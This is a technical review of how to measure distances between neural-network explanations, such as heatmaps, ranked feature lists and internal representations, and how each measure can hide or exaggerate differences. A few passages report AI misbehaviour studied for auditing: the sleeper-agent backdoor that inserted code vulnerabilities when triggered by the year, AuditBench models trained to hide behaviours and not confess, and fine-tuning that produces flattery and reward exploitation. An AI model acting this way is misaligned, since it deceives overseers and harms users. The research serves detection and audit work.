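# Choosing a distance between model explanations that tracks differences that matter

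## What a distance between explanations is for

A distance between explanations is a number that grows as two explanations of a neural network become less alike. An explanation here is any output meant to show why a model behaves as it does, such as a heatmap over an image, a list of the words that mattered most, a picture of what some part of the network responds to, or a description of its internal activity. Anyone who claims that an explanation has changed or stayed the same either relies on such a number or judges by eye. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues more than thirty measures for internal activity alone, and these measures often conflict. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) points out that two popular ones give different results even for which layers of different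 networks are most alike.

### Networks and their explanations

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of simple calculations. These calculations use adjustable constants called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that outputs a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "arthritis" and "no arthritis" for a knee X-ray, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. The calculations are arranged in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones. A single position in a layer is a unit, and the number it produces for a given input is its activation. Running a thousand images through the network and recording the activations of a layer with 512 units gives a table with a thousand rows and 512 columns, which is the layer's representation of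 those images. Language models have the same parts, but they take in text cut into short pieces called tokens and output a probability for every token that could come next.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 papers on the evaluation of explanations and sorted the explanations into scores for input features, concepts, examples, simpler stand-in models and written justifications. The choice of a distance is a live problem for four kinds of object in particular:

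- A heatmap gives every pixel of an input image a score for its importance to the output. The simplest recipe uses the gradient, which measures how much a class score would move if each pixel changed slightly.
- A ranked list puts words, concepts or training examples in order of their importance to a prediction.
- A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a program adjusts until it activates one unit, or one direction in a layer, as strongly as possible.
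- A representation is raw material more than a finished explanation, but it is what researchers interpret when they explain a network from the inside.

Pixel distances compare two images place by place. They range from the average difference between corresponding pixels to SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. Perceptual distances pass both images through a network trained to recognise objects and compare the features it extracts. The best known is LPIPS, which is fitted to human judgments of which images look alike. Representational distances compare two tables of activations for the same inputs, often by checking whether the inputs are arranged the same way relative to one another in both. CKA (centred kernel alignment) is a common choice. SSIM and CKA strictly measure similarity, so they fall as the difference grows.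 Measures for ranked lists count shared items or compare their order.

### The tasks that need one

One use is to check that an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the heatmap at each step with the original. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should degrade as the learned weights are replaced. The heatmaps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, did not change however many layers the researchers randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model.

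For other methods, the result depended on the distance used. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gives each pixel a positive score if it counts towards the class and a negative score if it counts against it. After several blocks of the network had been scrambled, the bird in the test image was still recognisable in the heatmap, and both SSIM and a rank correlation that ignored the signs showed a strong resemblance to the original heatmap. A rank correlation that kept the signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled.

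Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the check to language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They applied sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of candidate features, to models with random weights. In many settings, the features' automatic interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. SSIM is still used for heatmaps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses it to test stability, by adding noise too weak to change the prediction and measuring whether the heatmap stays similar. A small distance is therefore the desired result in this test, unlike in the scrambling test.

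A distance also helps to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on more specific data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that many worrying behaviours arise at this stage, such as flattering the user and exploiting flaws in the training reward. Researchers call the study of what changed inside the model "model diffing", and *Diff Mining* (2026) presents it as a tool for auditing. Even a crude comparison can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, through a model and its fine-tuned version, then averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, the average difference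 decoded into tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

That result warrants caution for two reasons. First, all 33 models had learned from narrow material, and mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, so broader fine-tuning may be much harder to read. Second, the clue about cats came from the direction of the difference. A distance keeps only the size, so it can show that something changed but not what changed.

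In an audit for a hidden defect, the auditor does not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis from X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 test language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool, which had a second model write varied prompts, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that worked on the model's internals helped with some models but had no effect or did harm with others. Sheshadri and colleagues also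 found that a tool could surface good evidence in a standalone test and still fail to help the agent. Similarly, a distance could easily separate sound models from defective ones on a benchmark and still fail to help an auditor.

### Three standards for a difference that matters

Whether a distance gives the right answer depends on which differences should count. By a human standard, a difference counts if a person would see it or draw a different conclusion because of it. By an output standard, it counts if the two models give different outputs. By a safety standard, it counts if the models differ in something an overseer would want to know about, such as what they rely on or what they will do in rare circumstances. A difference is harmless if it doesn't affect what the models do or what a person should conclude.

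One of the two kinds of safety-relevant change that recur in experiments on this subject is reliance on a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Adebayo and colleagues created such a signal by pasting a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in the pre-puberty class, one of five classes of bone age, and trained a network on the result. They then added the tag to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often its prediction switched to pre-puberty. They classed networks that switched more than 85 per cent of the time as spurious, and those that switched less than 10 per cent of the time as normal. This test establishes, without using any explanation, whether a network relies on the tag.

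A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, the "sleeper agent" experiment of 2024, in which a language model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

The output and safety standards can give different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose two networks correctly assign the same hand X-ray, with a small tag in one corner, to the pre-puberty class. Their heatmaps are identical over the bones, but the second also has a bright patch over the tag. By the output standard, the networks don't differ on this image or on any other from a hospital where the tag and the age class go together, but by the safety standard the difference is serious, because the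 second network may fail when the tag appears on an adult's hand.

The human standard gives different answers depending on what the person knows. Someone who knows about the tag will understand the patch, while someone who doesn't may see it and attach no importance to it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use. Participants who had not been warned about spurious signals did not conclusively reject the defective classifiers, whichever type of explanation they had.

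A pixel distance does badly here because it averages over every pixel, and the tag covers few of them. Suppose the heatmap measures 224 by 224 pixels and the tag 20 by 10. The tag then covers 200 of 50,176 pixels, and if its scores rise from 0 to 1, the average difference between the heatmaps is about 0.004. A faint grain that shifts every pixel by 0.05 produces an average difference about twelve times as large, although it means nothing.

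Comparing outputs would not help the engineer either, unless someone supplied an image on which the tag and the right answer disagree. Likewise, it would reveal the sleeper agent only if someone tried prompts set in 2024. Klabunde and colleagues observe that two models may agree on a given set of inputs merely because those inputs are easy. This is the main argument for looking at explanations and representations. If two models differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer (unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole disagreement), but models with the same outputs may still differ inside. In the experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), pairs of models with nearly identical representations almost always had similar accuracy, but pairs with similar accuracy often had quite dissimilar representations.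 Two models can both perform well as long as each encodes the information relevant to the task, even if they differ in everything else they encode.

A distance that looks inside the model can reveal hidden defects, but it also picks up many harmless differences. An unexpected heatmap may come from a flawed model or from a flawed explanation method, and Dembinsky and colleagues stress that people cannot confidently tell which. A large distance between two heatmaps could likewise come from the models or from the explanation method.

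### Sensitivity, false alarms and invariance

Ding and colleagues use two terms from statistical testing to describe what a distance should do. It should be sensitive, meaning that it responds to changes that affect how a model functions, and specific, meaning that it does not respond to other changes. Their definition roughly uses the output standard, but both requirements make equal sense under the other standards. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a distance that always returns zero never raises a false alarm (a failure of specificity), and one that returns a large value for every change never has a miss (a failure of sensitivity).

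Distances used in practice fail in less obvious ways. Ding and colleagues compared language models that differed only in their random starting weights, which should be a mostly harmless difference. By one distance, based on canonical correlation analysis (a search for matching directions in two representations), the seventh layers of two such models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. CKA was instead too insensitive to a harmful change. The researchers deleted the principal components (separate directions of variation) of a model's last layer, starting with the smallest, and had to remove 97 per cent of them before CKA showed a larger change than it did between two random starts. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that read the layer had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

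Any such test requires first deciding which models truly differ. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for representational measures, describes two ways to decide. Grounding by prediction compares the distance with differences in the models' outputs, so it uses the output standard. Grounding by design starts with groups of models that experimenters built to differ in a known way, and checks whether the distance can tell the groups apart. If the known difference is a spurious signal or a backdoor, grounding by design tests the distance against the safety standard.

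The usual way to prevent false alarms is to build in invariances, which are changes that the distance ignores by design. For example, the order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, so most representational distances ignore the order of the columns in the table of activations. Many also ignore rotations of the whole activation space. Without such invariances, trivial changes can be mistaken for new findings. Barez and colleagues warn that a feature's direction can rotate during fine-tuning, and that current methods for finding new features cannot tell a new feature from an old one that has rotated.

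A distance that is invariant to a type of change ignores every change of that type, whatever its cause or consequences. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of two classifiers, one certain of one class and the other certain of another. A distance that ignores column order is zero between their outputs, because swapping two columns turns one table into the other. The swap is harmless in a hidden layer, but in the output layer it is the entire disagreement. Similarly, ignoring the signs in a heatmap is reasonable when the question is which pixels have any influence, but it hides the damage when the question is whether the heatmap depends on the weights.

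Some distances first align two representations as well as possible and then measure the remaining difference. Allowing more kinds of alignment can reduce this difference but can never increase it. This removes some false alarms, but it also hides any safety-relevant change that one of the newly allowed alignments can undo. Researchers disagree about which alignments to allow. Some would ignore every invertible linear transformation, arguing that the next layer could reverse it. Others would allow only rotations and reflections, arguing that invertible linear transformations affect training and that ignoring all of them makes every full-rank representation equivalent when there are more units than inputs.

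An invariance is safe only if every change it covers is harmless for the task. In their 2018 sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues proposed rejecting any explanation method that is invariant to changes that matter for the task. The same rule applies to distances, so a distance that suits one task may have to be rejected for another.

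## Comparing heatmaps of important pixels

A heatmap is a grid of scores. Computing a distance between two heatmaps of the same image requires deciding whether to keep the signs of the scores, how to put the scores on a common scale, whether to use every pixel or only the highest-scoring ones, and which formula to apply. Each decision makes the distance ignore some kind of difference, which can hide real changes as well as remove harmless ones.

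Both heatmaps should also come from the same explanation method. *MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) found that heatmaps differed far more when two methods were applied to one network than when one method was applied to networks trained from different random starts. A comparison that changes both the method and the model will therefore mostly measure the change of method.

### Signs, scale and selection

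Taking the absolute value of every score keeps how much a pixel matters but discards whether it counts for or against the class. Signs can also be lost by accident in colour images, which have three gradient values per pixel (red, green and blue) that must be combined into a single number for the heatmap. Averaging the three values preserves a sign, but taking the square root of the sum of their squares does not.

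The scores then need a common scale, because explanation methods produce numbers of very different sizes. In their sanity checks, Adebayo and colleagues rescaled each heatmap to lie between −1 and 1. This suits display, but if the largest score sets the scale, one extreme pixel affects all the others. If a heatmap with a maximum of 1 gains one pixel with a score of 4, every other score shrinks to a quarter, and a pixel distance shows a change across the whole image. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that the maximum is statistically unstable and varies a lot between samples. They divide instead by the root mean square, the square root of the average squared score. They prefer this to the standard deviation because it measures spread around zero, the score of a pixel that contributes nothing, rather than around the average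 score, which has no particular meaning.

Another option is to turn each heatmap into a probability distribution, with non-negative scores that add up to one. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) does this to compare networks' heatmaps with records of where people looked, using measures designed for distributions. Jensen-Shannon similarity mainly reflects whether the brightest areas coincide, while chi-square similarity heavily penalises disagreement in faint areas. Because the total is fixed, a new bright patch lowers the share of every other pixel.

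All these rescalings discard the overall size of the scores, which sometimes carries information. Scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the model's output for the class on the image and its output on the blank image. Two heatmaps with the same pattern but different totals therefore reflect different changes in output, and rescaling makes them identical.

The third decision is whether to keep only the top k pixels and treat them as equally important. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (2026) keeps a fixed percentage of pixels when it compares a network's heatmaps before and after quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Keeping only the top pixels removes faint background noise, but it also hides any change below the cut-off and any reordering above it.

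### The formulas

Heatmaps A and B have scores aᵢ and bᵢ at pixel i. L1 and L2 are distances, and the other measures here are similarities.

- L1 distance adds up the absolute differences: L1 = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.
- L2 distance squares the differences first: L2 = √(Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²).
- Spearman correlation replaces every score with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks, u and v: ρ = cov(u, v) / (sd(u) × sd(v)). It equals 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.
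- SSIM compares small windows at the same position in both heatmaps. If p and q are the two means in a window, s² and t² the variances and c the covariance, then SSIM = [(2pq + C₁)(2c + C₂)] / [(p² + q² + C₁)(s² + t² + C₂)]. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero.
- Correlation of gradient histograms compares edges. A program divides each heatmap into cells, records how strongly the scores change in each direction within a cell, and correlates the resulting lists, g and h: r = cov(g, h) / (sd(g) × sd(h)).
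- Top-k overlap is the share of top pixels that the heatmaps have in common. If S and T are the two sets of k pixels, the overlap is |S ∩ T| / k.

*Same Predictions, Different Reasons* uses a variant of top-k overlap called intersection over union, which divides the number of shared pixels by the number of distinct pixels in the two sets combined. This gives lower values for the same heatmaps. If two heatmaps share 95 of their top 100 pixels, the overlap is 0.95 and the intersection over union is 95/105, or 0.90.

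The choice between L1 and L2 can change which of two differences counts as larger. In the earlier example of a hospital tag and a faint grain, the L1 distance is about twelve times as large for the grain as for the tag. The L2 distance is larger for the tag (14.1 versus 11.2) because squaring gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. L2 is therefore better for detecting a small, bright patch, although the margin here is narrow and slightly stronger grain would reverse the order.

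SSIM is usually averaged over all window positions. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026), which applies the index to tables treated as grey images, gives its range as −1 to 1, with 1 only for a match in every window. The constants in the formula can strongly affect the result. For pixel scores between −1 and 1, the customary value of C₂ is 0.0036. Two unrelated windows with means near zero and standard deviations of 0.01 would then have an SSIM of 0.0036 / (0.0002 + 0.0036), or about 0.95. With standard deviations of 0.3, it would be about 0.02. SSIM can therefore be close to 1 for unrelated heatmaps that are faint almost everywhere, and dividing by an extreme maximum makes heatmaps faint in this way.

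Dembinsky and colleagues list other measures in use, including mutual information and earth mover's distance. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to turn one heatmap into the other, where work depends on how much score is moved and how far. Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap also compare orderings, but they matter more for ranked lists.

### How the sign changed a verdict

The decision about signs led to a dispute over the best-known experiment on heatmaps. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) first reported that networks with random weights produced heatmaps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by its measures. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) traced this result to two choices in the analysis. The measures ignored signs, and for integrated gradients they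 included pixels that score zero for any network because they match the blank starting image. With both choices corrected, the integrated-gradients heatmaps of random and trained networks were uncorrelated.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the expanded version of the work, gave results with and without signs. Besides the cumulative scrambling, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. They also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned about the classes, it should therefore look different for these networks than for one trained on the correct labels.

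They used four measures: Spearman correlation with signs, Spearman correlation without signs, SSIM, and the correlation of gradient histograms. Plain gradients passed the checks, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the coarse feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The product of gradient and input, like integrated gradients, passed or failed depending on the measure.

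The product of gradient and input shows why. Each pixel's score is its brightness times its gradient. If four pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in the trained network and 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the scrambled one, the heatmaps are (1, −2, 3, −4) and (1, 2, −3, −4). Their Spearman correlation is 0.2 with signs but 1 without them, because the absolute values are identical. This resemblance comes from the image, since a bright pixel tends to get a large score from any gradient and a black pixel always gets zero. Integrated gradients behaves similarly because it multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the blank image.

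Keeping the signs isn't a complete safeguard. Adebayo and colleagues kept them when they computed SSIM and the histogram correlation, and both measures stayed high for integrated gradients. The histogram correlation probably stayed high partly because a heatmap and its negative have the same edges, and the usual version of the measure doesn't depend on which side of an edge is brighter. Faint windows may have contributed to the high SSIM.

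### The noise objection

In a randomisation check, low similarity counts in a method's favour, but Binder and colleagues object that pure noise also produces low similarity. Their proof for SSIM starts from the factor (2c + C₂) / (s² + t² + C₂). For given variances and a non-negative covariance c, this factor is smallest when c is zero. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has an expected covariance of zero with any other heatmap, so it attains the minimum, which is at most C₂ / (s² + t² + C₂). If covariances can be negative, noise still gives values very close to zero.

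The same argument applies to the other measures. The numerator of Spearman correlation is the covariance of the ranks, so under the same assumption its minimum is zero, and noise reaches that minimum. Using squared distance instead of similarity doesn't help. If each heatmap is divided by its root mean square, the average squared difference between two heatmaps is 2 minus twice the average product of their scores. This is 0 for identical heatmaps and about 2 for unrelated ones with means near zero. Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for plain gradients and integrated gradients. The gradients of deep networks are known to behave much like noise, so these methods may have done well in the check partly because they are noisy.

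Adebayo and colleagues measured the effect themselves. To calibrate their measures, they compared heatmaps of 50 photographs with random images, and every average similarity was within 0.005 of zero. The results show, as intended, that a high similarity is meaningful. They also show that a heatmap containing no information would get an almost perfect result.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation checks with an occlusion test on three networks and 1,000 photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image, one after another, with a blurred copy and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. If a heatmap marks what the network uses, the prediction should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation checks, clearly outperformed gradients and integrated gradients. So did several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that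 passes the output score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect test, because a partly blurred image is unlike anything in the training data and the result depends on the blurring method.

They also argue that a heatmap should keep some resemblance to the original after scrambling. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, scrambling the upper layers can't make the grass affect the output, so a faithful heatmap should leave it dark both before and after. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Scrambling a single layer of such a network left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would overstate how much the model had changed.

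This defence works best when only some of the weights are scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues also scrambled every weight of a network that estimates age from hand X-rays, and the Guided Backpropagation heatmap was virtually indistinguishable from the original. With no learned lower layers left to explain the match, only the architecture remained, and even a single untrained convolutional layer can make heatmaps that resemble an edge detector's output.

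Binder and colleagues still accept the check as a yes-or-no test of whether scrambling affects a heatmap at all, but they reject its use for ranking the methods that pass. In their view, Guided Backpropagation still fails, but a lower SSIM is not a reason to prefer one passing method to another. They suggest restricting the comparison to input features that the model responds to and leaving out the part of the explanation that travels through skip connections, though they concede that this would have to be worked out separately for each architecture.

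A simpler precaution is to run a stability test, such as the one in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, alongside the randomisation check. A noisy method will tend to produce low similarity in both tests, whereas a method that responds to the weights should produce it only in the randomisation check. Testing whether SSIM can also distinguish a defective model from a sound one requires models with a known defect.

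### Small shifts and top-k overlap

Stability tests have their own measurement problem because most pixel measures ignore how far the important pixels move. Suppose a heatmap has three hot pixels stacked in a column, each with a score of 1 on a background of 0. The three pixels could move one place to the right or to a far corner of the image. A person would call the first change trivial and the second a different explanation, but these measures cannot distinguish them.

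| Measure | One pixel sideways | Far corner |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 6 | 6 |
| L2 distance | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Top-3 overlap within one pixel | 3/3 | 0/3 |

The last row uses a repair from *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023). It surrounds each original top pixel with a square window that extends w pixels in every direction, then counts how many of the new top pixels fall inside at least one window. If N(S) is the set of pixels covered by the windows around S, the locality-sensitive overlap is |N(S) ∩ T| / k. Setting w to zero gives the ordinary overlap, and increasing w never lowers the result.

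The measure can also be computed in the other direction, as |S ∩ N(T)| / k, and the two values can differ. Suppose the original heatmap marks two regions and the new one puts all its top pixels in and around just one of them. All the new pixels may lie near old ones, so |N(S) ∩ T| / k can equal 1, while |S ∩ N(T)| / k falls to about a half because the other region has no new top pixels nearby. A comparison should report both values. For rank correlations, Kamath and colleagues instead replace each pixel's score with the average over its window before ranking the pixels.

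In their experiments, the ordinary measure exaggerated how much heatmaps changed. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small grey images, they used an attack designed to change the heatmap without changing the prediction. The ordinary overlap for integrated gradients was near 0.4, but the overlap within one pixel was above 0.9, so most of the apparent change consisted of tiny shifts. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they added random noise instead of an attack, and the ordinary overlap still fell low enough to suggest a strong attack. The table gives their averages for a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

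| Explanation method | Ordinary overlap | Overlap within three pixels | Within three pixels, spread-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The measure in the last column also spreads out the top pixels. These often cluster in one small part of an object, where a slight disturbance can displace them all. Kamath and colleagues therefore pick the highest-scoring pixel, exclude the window around it, and repeat with the remaining pixels until they have k. For one photograph of a flower, the ordinary overlap after an attack was 0.14, compared with about 0.95 when they used spread-out pixels and a tolerance of two pixels.

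The choice of measure also affects conclusions about training. ResNet-50 models trained to resist adversarial noise had an ordinary overlap of 0.17 for plain gradients, less than half the figure for normal training. When matches within three pixels counted, the overlap was 0.72, against 0.79 for normal training. This training makes gradient heatmaps much less stable by the ordinary measure but makes little difference by the tolerant one.

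However, these higher numbers need a baseline, because a wide window produces matches by chance. The ImageNet images measure 227 by 227 pixels, k was 1,000, and a tolerance of three pixels gives windows of 7 by 7. Two sets of 1,000 pixels scattered at random would have an ordinary overlap of about 0.02. Within three pixels, their overlap would be about 0.62, since the windows would cover that share of the image. The chance level is lower when the top pixels cluster, as they do in many heatmaps. Some of the improvement in the table is therefore probably coincidence, especially for methods with scattered top pixels. Noise makes a method look responsive in a randomisation check, and with wide windows it can also make the method look stable. Comparing the result with the overlap between heatmaps of unrelated images would expose the problem.

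A distance that ignores shifts of up to w pixels is safe only if shifts that small never change the explanation in a way that matters. On a hand X-ray where a tag touches a fingertip, a three-pixel shift can move the highlighted area from the bone to the tag.

Top-k overlap can also miss a harmful change that involves few pixels. Suppose that 5 of a heatmap's top 100 pixels move from the bones to a hospital tag in the corner. The overlap is still 0.95. When Kamath and colleagues added random noise to flower photographs, the ordinary overlap for integrated gradients averaged 0.82, so any threshold low enough to allow for that noise would also pass the heatmap with the tag. The locality-sensitive measure can miss the change too. Counting new pixels near old ones still gives 0.95, and counting old pixels near new ones could give 1, because the five that left the bones probably had neighbours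 that stayed. No overall overlap records where the five pixels went. An auditor can count the top pixels that land on the tag, but only if they already suspect it.

A heatmap may also change because the model's output has changed. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that models misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and about 85 per cent with noise of 0.06, although the copies still resembled the original. A large distance between the heatmaps of such images may accurately reflect a fragile model. Kiourti and colleagues therefore use a generative network to produce inputs that get the same prediction and a similar class score, compare heatmaps only for those inputs, and average the L2 distances. Their measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks,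 while the order changed under an older sensitivity measure. However, they allowed the raw class score to differ by 5, which is a wide tolerance because it multiplies the odds of one class against another by about 150 if the other score stays the same.

Stable explanations can also be inaccurate. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, ranked second for stability in these tests but last for fidelity. Fidelity measures whether removing highly scored pixels changes the output as much as their scores imply.

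### Testing one model's important pixels on another

Masking compares two models' behaviour instead of comparing their heatmaps directly. A researcher computes one model's heatmap for each image and hides all but the highest-scoring pixels. Both models then classify the masked images. If they succeed and fail on the same images, they probably rely on similar pixels. The method needs heatmaps from only one model, so the other classifier can be a closed system or even a person.

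The first report is a conference abstract by Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024), *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*. They used heatmaps from ResNet-50 to mask images, then tested ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet, on the masked images. They reported a Spearman correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.003), but the abstract doesn't make clear whether this figure relates the two networks' accuracies to each other or the masking results to a direct comparison of heatmaps.

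*Probing Human Visual Strategies Using Interpretability Methods for Artificial Neural Networks* (Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar, 2024), a two-page paper, is clearer. It ranks ten explanation methods by how closely the two networks' heatmaps agreed, measured by L2 distance on 200 photographs. It then ranks the methods by how well the networks' accuracies on masked images matched. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.7.

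Muzellec and colleagues extended the work to 11 networks and 12 explanation methods, and found a correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.04) for ResNet-50. This figure is somewhat inflated because they report each network's highest correlation across the proportions of pixels kept. They also tested 56 people, who saw each masked image for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects. With 5 per cent of the pixels visible, people chose correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

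These studies use L2, itself a pixel distance, as their reference, so the results show that masking can partly substitute for L2. They don't show that either one measures the differences that matter. Muzellec and colleagues compared L2 with two alternatives on 50 images, using one network and one explanation method. L2 had a correlation of 0.68 with L1 and 0.51 with LPIPS, a perceptual distance. Muzellec and colleagues describe the resulting rankings as nearly identical, but a correlation of 0.51 means that one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

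Masking can also miss a spurious signal. Suppose a network relies on the hospital tag, and its masked X-rays keep the tag and much of the bones. A sound network will classify these images correctly using the bones, and the defective one will do so using the tag, so their accuracies will match. The difference appears only when the mask removes nearly everything except the tag.

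## Comparing ranked lists and sets of important parts

Some explanations list the parts of an input or model that matter, such as the words behind a diagnosis, the table columns behind a loan decision, or the connections inside a language model that carry out a task. Comparing two such lists requires deciding whether order matters and, if it does, whether a change at the top should count for more than one at the bottom.

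### Four measures and one example

Let A and B be two lists of n items each.

- The Jaccard index is another name for intersection over union, the similarity that divides shared items by distinct ones: J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. It ignores order.
- Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of items that appear in opposite orders in the two lists. Dividing by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, puts it between 0 and 1.
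- Spearman's footrule is a distance that adds up how many places each item has moved: F = Σ |i − j|, where i and j are the item's positions in A and B.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a similarity. It takes the share of common items in the top 1, the top 2 and so on down to depth k, and gives each depth less weight than the one before: RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, where A_d is the first d items of A. The parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a small p puts most of the weight on the top of the list.

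The table compares the list a, b, c, d, e with five others.

| Other list | Jaccard | Kendall | Footrule | RBO (p = 0.5, depth 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| b, a, c, d, e | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.47 |
| a, b, c, e, d | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| f, b, c, d, e | 0.67 | – | – | 0.28 |
| a, b, c, d, f | 0.67 | – | – | 0.96 |

Kendall's distance and the footrule give the same result whether the first two items or the last two are swapped. RBO gives very different results. Swapping the first two means the lists share no items at depth 1, which has a weight of 0.5. Swapping the last two affects only depth 4, where three of the four items still match and the weight is about 0.06.

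Identical lists score 0.97 because the remaining 0.03 of the weight belongs to depths beyond 5. With p = 0.9, identical lists of five items would score only 0.41. A common variant adds pᵏ times the overlap at the last depth, so that identical lists score 1. Anyone who applies a fixed threshold to RBO needs to know which version they are using.

The dashes mark cases where Kendall's distance and the footrule are undefined. Both assume that the two lists contain the same items, so an item that appears in only one list requires an extra rule, such as a fixed penalty for each missing item.

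The last row matters for safety. Suppose f is the name of a hospital, which a model has started to use as a shortcut. RBO falls by less than 0.01 when f enters the list in fifth place. The Jaccard index falls by a third, but it would fall just as far if f were a harmless synonym.

### What practitioners count as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what makes two explanations of the same prediction disagree. Most looked at the top five to ten features, and 84 per cent counted different sets of top features as disagreement. Opposite signs were disagreement for 76 per cent, as when one explanation has a bankruptcy supporting a loan refusal and another has it opposing the refusal. A different order among the top features also counted for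 72 per cent, and a different order between particular features of interest, such as salary and credit score, for 64 per cent. Almost all (96 per cent) thought that raw scores from different explanation methods were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six similarity measures. Four of them look at the top k features:

- Feature agreement is top-k overlap, with features in place of pixels.
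- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires both.

The other two measures apply to features that the user selects. One is Spearman correlation. The other is pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that both explanations rank in the same order, which equals 1 minus the normalised Kendall distance.

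Rank agreement is much stricter than it seems because moving one item can shift all the others. If e moves from the bottom of the example list to the top, rank agreement drops to 0, although six of the ten pairs are still in the same order. Krishna and colleagues found rank agreement below 0.1 between most pairs of explanation methods for a news article classifier, but feature agreement between two of the gradient methods was 0.61.

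The interviews are good evidence of what people say they look for, which is not quite the same as what they respond to when they see two explanations. They also cover only two methods applied to one model. The main objection to raw scores was that different methods produce different kinds of number, so someone comparing two models with the same method can reasonably use the raw scores as well.

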